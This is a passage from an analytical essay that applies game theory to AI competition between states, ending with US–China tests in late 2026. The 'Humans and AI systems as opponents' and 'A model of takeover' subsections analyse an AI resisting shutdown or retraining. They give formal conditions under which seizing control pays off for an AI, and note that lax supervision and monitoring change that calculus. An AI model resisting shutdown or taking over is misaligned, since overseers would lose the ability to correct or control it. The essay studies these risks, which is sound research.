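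The warning sign in a commitment race is a government announcing, before it has discussed a demand with anyone, that its systems will enforce that demand automatically. A rival that responds with an automatic demand of its own has probably stopped looking for terms both could accept. The safest time to compare the two programs is before either side switches them on.

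## Allowing for third states, companies and AI systems as players

A program that binds two states does not constrain a third state outside it. Extra players can make an attack riskier, but they also give the attacker potential partners and other suspects who could be blamed. The strengths and payoffs below are illustrative.

### Three states with no ruler

Suppose three states have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and the stronger side always wins. Any two together can beat the third. The strongest state could beat either of the others alone, but the remaining state might then be able to beat it. If the strongest conquers the weakest, loses 10 units of strength in the war and can't immediately use what it has captured, it falls to 30, and the state with 35 can beat it.

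Let x be the attacker's strength, y the victim's and z the bystander's. Let c be the strength the war costs the attacker, and a the share of the victim's strength that the attacker can quickly put to use. The attacker stays ahead of the bystander only if

x − c + ay > z.

With c at 10, a has to be more than 20 percent. Sabotage captures nothing, so a is zero, and the strongest state has to lose less than 5 units in the retaliation for sabotage to be worthwhile. Two leading AI powers that wrecked each other's datacenters would have a similar problem. If each lost 15 units, they would have 25 and 20 left, and the third state would have caught up with the stronger one and passed the weaker one.

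A leader is safe from the other two only when its strength exceeds their total of 60, so AI would have to make the strongest state more than 50% stronger. The others have until then to join forces, but they also have to be able to combine their strength. Two armies can attack on two fronts, but two countries with second-rate AI models may not be able to build a first-rate one together. To beat the leader now, they would need to use more than two-thirds of their combined strength against it.

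Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, asked whether every state can stay independent when no outside authority enforces agreements. In their model, each state tries to maximize a resource that also measures its ability to defeat others. They found at least one world in which a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty, though they compare that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

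In the example, suppose the two stronger states plan to divide the weakest. Neither can let the other end up with more than 50 units, because the one left with less would be the next victim, so the strongest can take only 10 units and its partner 15. The weakest can offer the strongest those 10 units in advance. The strongest then gains as much as it would from the war, without fighting. With 50 units, it can neither beat the other two combined nor lose to them. All three survive, although the weakest has given up 40 percent of its resources.

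This peace depends on exact knowledge of everyone's strength. If the state at 50 had a secret AI project worth another 2 units, it could conquer both of the others.

### Whether benefits match power

People often assume that rivals are safest when they are equally strong, while others think peace is safest when one state is clearly dominant. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, found that neither is right in general. In his model two states bargain over territory, and either can go to war instead of accepting an offer. The risk of war depends on the gap between a state's chance of winning and the share of the territory it already holds. If d is that gap, and each side thinks the other's cost of war could be anything from nothing to the value of the whole territory, the chance of war is

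d − d²

until d reaches one-half, after which it stays at 25 percent.

| One state's chance of winning | Its share of the territory | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 0 |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | 0 |
| 80 percent | 50 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 21 percent |

If each side knew how much the other would lose by fighting, the satisfied state would offer the dissatisfied one just enough to prevent a war. Because it doesn't know this, it makes an offer that may lead to war. In the third row, a satisfied state that would lose 0.2 of the territory's value by fighting offers nothing and accepts a 30 percent chance of war. One that would lose 0.6 offers a tenth of the territory and still accepts a 20 percent chance.

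The 25 percent ceiling comes from the assumed range of costs. The result that war does not happen when benefits match power is more robust, and holds for any states that don't enjoy risk. The historical evidence doesn't settle whether it is right. Some statistical studies find that equal power is safer, some find that dominance is safer, and others find no difference. Powell suggests that the studies may disagree partly because they did not account for what each side already held, which is hard to measure.

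The finding matters for AI because AI could change the balance of power much faster than the division of benefits. If AI raised a state's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent while the state still held half of what was in dispute, the risk given by the formula would rise from zero to 16 percent. Renegotiating could lower the risk again, though the model holds power fixed and so leaves out the commitment problem.

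The model also has only two states. With three, there may be no division that satisfies everyone. Suppose any two states would defeat the third with probability w, at a joint cost of c, measured as a share of everything in dispute. To prefer peace, each pair must already hold at least w − c. Adding up the three pairs counts each state's share twice, so all three can be satisfied only if

c ≥ w − 2/3.

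Among three states, some pair can always gain by attacking the third, however the three divide the benefits, unless the war would cost the attackers enough. It must cost them at least a third of the stake if victory is certain, or 13 percent if their chance of winning is 80 percent. Even when war costs less than this, the pair may hold back because each would have to trust the other after the victory. This commitment problem between potential allies can protect the third state.

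### When the victim cannot be sure who attacked

A third state can also matter without joining a war if it could plausibly be blamed for an attack. In 2018 Russian military hackers attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics from North Korean internet addresses, according to American officials. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender that faces several possible attackers. The defender sees an imperfect clue, works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and retaliates if it is sure enough.

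With a single kind of clue, a suspect attacks when its gain, measured as a share of what retaliation would cost it, is greater than

(a − f) × r,

where a is the chance that its attack produces the clue, f the chance that the clue appears when nobody has attacked, and r the chance that the defender then retaliates against this suspect. With a at 0.6, f at 0.1 and r at 0.7, the limit is 0.35, so a state that would gain 0.3 holds back. False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that may be punished anyway has less to lose by attacking.

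Suppose two suspects each attack half the time when they have an opportunity, and the clue fits both equally well. The defender then puts the probability of each being responsible at 50 percent. If one starts attacking 90 percent of the time, the probability for the other falls to 36 percent, and the defender becomes less willing to punish it. If r drops to 0.5, the second suspect's limit falls to 0.25. The state that would gain 0.3 now attacks, although only the other suspect's behavior has changed. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, every other suspect attacks at least as often as before.

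Better detection usually helps, such as when it reduces false alarms or catches more attacks without making culprits harder to identify, but it can backfire. In one example, Iran tries to deter Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israeli attacks, and only a Saudi attack can produce one of its two clues. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent.

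Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. The clue that used to prove Saudi guilt now makes it only 38 percent likely, so Iran stops retaliating over it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. The additional Saudi attacks reduce the probability of Israeli guilt, given the clue that points to Israel, to 62 percent. Iran stops retaliating over that clue too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

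Getting better at identifying attackers can lead to more attacks, even when the improvement only adds information. Suppose American investigators discover code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only a quarter of attacks. When they don't find it, they become less sure that North Korea is responsible and less willing to retaliate. In this example, North Korea goes from attacking at a quarter of its opportunities to attacking at a third.

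Sabotage of AI projects would probably be harder to attribute than most cyberattacks, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. During the Stuxnet attack, Iranian engineers blamed their broken centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people. A laboratory that suspected sabotage might have to consider several governments, a competitor and its own staff. A state known for sabotaging rivals, as MAIM recommends, would also become a convenient suspect for attacks by others. Baliga and colleagues find that hackers prefer to impersonate suspects that are aggressive and easy to identify.

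They advise defenders to commit in advance to retaliating more than they would choose to after an attack, but not after every clue, since some evidence is too ambiguous. Defenders should aim the extra threats at the suspects that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Adding a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender is tempted to use it instead of a stronger one. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, find that a defender can sometimes deter attacks by signaling that it can retaliate, even when the signals are noisy.

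### When a company is a separate player

A company counts as a separate player if it can interfere with a rival's project, or refuse to, against its government's wishes. American laboratories control the most advanced models, but a foreign government may not regard them as independent. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military writers, responding to Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, treated private companies' abilities as an extension of state power. The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million, strengthen that impression. A rival could therefore attack a private laboratory to weaken a state that had little control over it.

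A rival can also blame a government for what its companies do. Suppose the rival is 95 percent sure that the American government will leave its datacenters alone, and holds back only if it is at least 86 percent sure that nobody will attack them. If it thinks that each of five American companies has an independent 3 percent chance of attacking, its confidence that nobody will attack falls to 82 percent, and it strikes first. The government could restore that confidence by forbidding companies to attack foreign networks and prosecuting those that do.

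However, making companies more obedient would take away some of a rival's reassurance, because a laboratory could no longer refuse to build weapons for its government. The rival would then have to judge the government alone.

### Humans and AI systems as opponents

An AI system could become a player too if it had goals its makers didn't want, could plan around human reactions and could act on its plans. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law, which treats an AI as its developer's property, would put humans and such systems in a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI shares 40 percent of its developer's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the developer has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The AI has reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans reason to act sooner.

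The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the program examples can also represent this game. Threatening to punish a badly behaved AI adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be shut down, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful, and because any gain to one side would be an equal loss to the other.

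They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, and both sides would lose all future deals if they went to war.

Treat the payoffs as lifetime totals, and let trade add g for each side in every year of peace. With a discount factor of δ, peace is worth at least as much as a surprise attack when

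g ≥ (1 − δ)(5 − 3).

At δ = 0.9, trade worth 0.2 a year is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For restraint to be the better choice, each side has to be at least 67 percent sure of the other's restraint if trade is worth 0.25 a year, but only 25 percent sure if it is worth 0.5.

Powell's formula also supports the proposal. An AI that owns nothing has a zero share of the benefits, so any power it gains creates a gap between its power and its share. If it had a 20 percent chance of winning a conflict, the formula would put the risk of war at 16 percent. The risk would be zero if the AI held a fifth of what was at stake, although humans might consider that a lot to give up.

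One objection is that AI may eventually have no use for human labor. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans could still have a comparative advantage, so trade would let AI systems concentrate on the work where their lead is greatest. This makes trade better than no trade, but not necessarily better than conquest, which would also give AI systems the land and energy that humans use. If the value of that land and energy grows large enough relative to g, the condition for peace fails.

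Property could also make an AI stronger each year, which creates the commitment problem Fearon described. Suppose the AI starts with a 10 percent chance of winning a conflict, and humans would lose two years' worth of the stake by fighting. By the earlier speed limit, humans would tolerate its chance rising by only 3.3 percentage points in a year, compared with 7.8 points for a rival that started with an even chance. An AI that wanted to be left alone might have to accept limits on its wealth. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea", but consider them a necessary basis for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

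### A model of takeover

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, looks at the AI's choice alone. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period until humans shut it down, which happens with probability h per period. It can instead pay a one-time cost C to take over and remove that risk for good. Taking over is the better choice when

C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

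With δ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown, taking over benefits the AI if it means giving up less than about 49 periods' reward. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1 percent, the limit falls to 8. If humans never shut the system down, it gains nothing by taking over. A promise not to shut it down would therefore help a great deal if the AI could believe it, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that it could.

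Saklakov proves that when an AI has nothing to lose by taking over, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because humans who understand this will shut it down first. Peace is possible if the AI would lose by taking over, either because the attempt itself would do it too much damage or because its goals count harm to humans as a loss. Checking which case applies could be very hard, since finding the best plan in such models is often computationally intractable.

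The model's results are pessimistic largely because it assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, then with a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, a takeover would need at least a 51 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, even if it had no other drawbacks. With a 0.1 percent chance of shutdown, it would need at least 92 percent. Monitoring and secure computers would therefore reduce the danger even if nobody could be sure of the AI's goals.

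Neither model allows for humans who disagree among themselves, or for several AI systems with different goals. Saklakov notes that two such systems might cooperate against humans or compete with each other, but proves nothing about either case. In the three-state example, an AI system with a strength of 25 could decide a conflict between rivals with strengths of 40 and 35. Each government would then have reason to offer it better terms than the other does, including less supervision. This is speculative, but rivalry between states could in this way undermine an agreement between humans and AI.

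### Signs that other players are upsetting the balance

A third state that builds up its forces while two others exhaust themselves may be preparing to exploit the winner. An alliance becomes more dangerous when its members agree beforehand how to divide a victim's assets, because this reduces the distrust that was holding them back.

A run of covert attacks that everyone blames on the usual suspect with little evidence is a worrying sign, because other attackers will notice that the same suspect will be blamed for theirs. Governments that stop prosecuting companies for hacking foreign rivals add players whom nobody can deter separately.

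With AI systems, the clearest signs would be attempts to acquire money or computing power without their owners' knowledge, or to interfere with the means of shutting them down. A government that relaxed its controls on such a system to keep up with a rival would make both conflicts harder to prevent.

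## The tests applied to the United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China are the rivals for whom these tests matter most. Neither is publicly known to have sabotaged the other's AI projects. Applied in order, the tests suggest that an open attack would not be worthwhile for either government today, but that covert sabotage by China is much closer to being worthwhile. As before, the payoffs and most of the probabilities are illustrative.

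### The gap in computing and models

Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's datacenter at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, Horinger is about 27 months behind Colossus 2.

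The gap in chip production is wider. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly 3 times as much computing from each gigabyte, an advantage that should grow to 9 times by 2028. By these estimates, Nvidia's total output is roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be roughly 100 times in 2028. Chinese chips do better on how fast they move data in and out of memory, where Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds them closing the gap.

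China could gain AI computing faster by importing chips than by making its own. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, even though these are still the most advanced chips China can buy, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

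Chinese models trail American models by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, partly because catching up takes less computing than pulling ahead. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the true lag is probably longer than the lag between released models.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They do not see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act in public as if they were racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race was created and spread almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying came from the technology industry,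 which gains from policies that favor competition.

They also point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which suggests it has not consistently raced either. This argument weakened on November 16, when the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those for foreign datacenters where Chinese companies rent computing power.

A lack of public signs is limited evidence, since a government racing in secret would also say little. The shortage of chips is better evidence, at least against a hidden Chinese project that is ahead of the American ones. China's latest five-year plan does tell the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*), but a government could want that without betting on superintelligence.

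China is therefore probably not racing now, though this could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push Beijing into one. American leaders may be treating a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma, and acting on that belief could turn it into one.

### Fear of a first strike, and Taiwan

Neither side has much reason to strike first in calm times. Both have nuclear weapons, and there is no public sign that either expects an attack on its datacenters soon. This conclusion is fairly certain for nuclear and conventional weapons but less so for cyberweapons, which a government may lose if it does not use them early.

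A crisis over Taiwan could change this. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. China could also reduce the American lead by stopping chip production in Taiwan, without attacking an American datacenter. If the largest datacenters depended entirely on Taiwanese chips, a year without new chips would leave the biggest at about 30 percent of the size it would otherwise have reached. If the American government expected this, it might want to act before the factories stopped. Xi Jinping raised Taiwan with President Trump when they met in November, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

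War games give some idea of how officials might behave in such a crisis. Keay and Peters (2026), in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, describe an exercise at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a war over Taiwan in 2030. They concluded that limited nuclear war could prove indecisive, and that the American side lost the conventional war because it was at first reluctant to risk escalation. The exercise was not about AI, but if American planners conclude that they should escalate sooner, China will have more reason to fear waiting.

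In July 2026, the think tank CSIS ran a war game in which members and staff of two House committees had to choose responses to simulated AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis (Defense One, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026). Such attacks could leave a government unsure whether it was facing a warning or the start of a war.

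RAND's Day After AGI exercises place participants in a mock meeting of the American government's top security officials, led by a simulated National Security Advisor. In each exercise, Predd and colleagues present a crisis that is also a step toward a future transformed by AI. RAND ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. In another, Two Moonshots, belief in a first-mover advantage made participants more aggressive. Participants advise only Washington, so the exercises are little help in predicting Beijing's response.

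In the two games that best match the sabotage question, American and Chinese players attacked each other's projects but kept building their own. These games are weak evidence that covert attacks would come early in a crisis and would not end the race.

### Growth, retaliation and shared danger

China has more to fear from a shift in power. Under the preventive-war condition, it would have a reason to attack if AI raised America's chance of winning a conflict by more than roughly 5 to 10 percentage points a year. The compute gap is large enough to produce a shift that large, but armed forces probably can't absorb new AI that quickly. The condition is therefore probably not met for open war (moderate confidence). Whether it is met for cyber operations is much less certain.

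American policy is making the test harder to pass. Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and called the American lead the best defense against them. The new chip rules came three days before the leaders met. In the basic game, suppose China values continued peace at 10 and a successful strike at 8. If tighter restrictions cut the value of peace to 7, restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

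The United States has less reason to attack. It has no monopoly on advanced AI to protect, since Chinese models follow American ones within months, and it can slow China with export rules, which are far less risky than sabotage.

The threat of nuclear retaliation gives both countries a strong reason to avoid open war. China has more than 600 warheads and the United States has more than 5,000, according to AP. If each Chinese warhead were a separate target, an attacker would need a 99.986 percent chance of destroying each one to bring the risk of any surviving below 8 percent. Warheads that share a missile or a storage site count as one target, but even with only 100 targets, the attacker would need a 99.92 percent chance of destroying each. This supports Fearon's view that a disarming strike is out of reach. One can be very confident in the American deterrent and fairly confident in the Chinese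 one, which is smaller and so more vulnerable to unexpected advances in sensing or cyberattack.

December's cryptography findings give Beijing a new reason to worry about its communications, because the American laboratories told their government first. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February, which also makes future arsenals harder to predict. China has little motive to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs.

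The shared risk of disaster has begun to influence companies more than governments. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Trump played down the need to slow and said "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because both value AI for competition.

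A leader whose rival is years behind in chips has room to slow down, even in Tan's bleak model. But this test's result is the least certain, because the companies could reverse those decisions and nobody outside the two governments knows how bad either thinks a disaster would be.

### What the two governments have agreed

In September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments formally agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold another session by November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents.

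The two governments described the dialogue in different terms. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still uses the term "AI". If the Americans later raise a concern about superintelligence in the usual sense, the two sides may not be discussing the same thing.

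Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and says that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

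Bessent described the main result the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. The understanding fits earlier Chinese statements that AI must stay under human control and extends a 2024 agreement between the two countries that covered only nuclear weapons.

There seems to be no public report of a separate November session of the dialogue, although the leaders' discussion may have replaced it. Trump and Xi should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

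EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear which incidents count. A laboratory losing control of a model would presumably qualify, but one finding a way to break widely used encryption might not.

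*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The word "major" leaves room for automated cyber operations, where a flash war is most likely. The understanding would seem to rule out software that retaliates by itself, which program equilibrium uses to punish an attack. Software that refuses to attack would still be allowed.

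Lonergan treats the September measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She points out that they are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI development. A channel of this kind can help after a false alarm, but it does little about the fear of being overtaken because it doesn't change what a country would gain by striking.

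With fairly high confidence, the United States and China pass the monitoring test for huge training runs and fail it for almost everything else. Epoch AI could estimate the size of Horinger from outside, so each government can probably see the other's largest sites. Neither government can easily see algorithms, unreleased models or computing that a company rents abroad.

The involvement of other states offers little reassurance. In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Attacks using AI agents also rose in the autumn, which makes a saboteur harder to identify because there are more suspects.

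### How the verdict could change

Combining the three-factor example with the test of sabotage threats shows how close China is to attacking. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 150 in a war. The table multiplies the chances that dominance is possible, that the United States is on track for it and that the United States would abuse it. As in the earlier example, covert sabotage has a 15 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of causing war, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces China's expected loss from domination by more than 3, which is 2 percent of 150.

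| Situation | Dominance is possible | U.S. is on track | It would abuse dominance | Expected loss | Loss averted by covert sabotage | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15 | 2.3 | No |
| American lead grows quickly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 38 | 5.8 | Yes |
| Better monitoring finds no bid for dominance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.9 | No |
| Better monitoring finds a bid | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 24 | 3.6 | Yes |
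| China doubts its nuclear force | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 27 | 4.1 | Yes |

Open attack is not worthwhile in any of these cases, and only extreme beliefs would change that conclusion. With the earlier figures, an open cyberattack would be worthwhile only if the expected loss were above 75, which requires all three chances to be about 91 percent. Missile strikes on datacenters would not be worthwhile even if domination were certain.

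The verdict on covert sabotage is fragile. If AI doubled the chance of success to 30 percent, or if confusion about who was responsible halved the risk of war, sabotage would be worthwhile at an expected loss above 10, and the answer in the first row would change to yes. Under the same test, the United States has much less reason to sabotage China, because its expected loss is only 4, given a 10 percent chance that China is on track and an 80 percent chance that it would abuse dominance.

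A fast-growing American lead is the change to watch most closely, because it raises two of the three chances. Washington could offset some of the effect by making abuse less likely. In the second row, sabotage stops being worthwhile if China's estimate of the chance of abuse falls from 60 percent to below 31 percent. A drop that large would take far more than the current agreements provide.

Better monitoring alone does not reassure a rival. If Beijing thinks there is an even chance that the United States is on track, accurate evidence will sometimes lower that estimate and sometimes raise it. Monitoring would make the third row more likely if the two governments had also agreed on a limit, because inspectors could then reassure Beijing by confirming American compliance.

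Doubt about nuclear retaliation also raises how sure a state must be of its rival's restraint, an effect the table leaves out. In the earlier example of devastating weapons, a state needed to be only about 5 percent sure. Suppose China came to believe that an American first strike could destroy most of its arsenal, so that being struck first was worth −30 instead of −13. China would then need to be 47 percent sure. Beijing might easily be that confident in a calm year, but perhaps not during a crisis over Taiwan.
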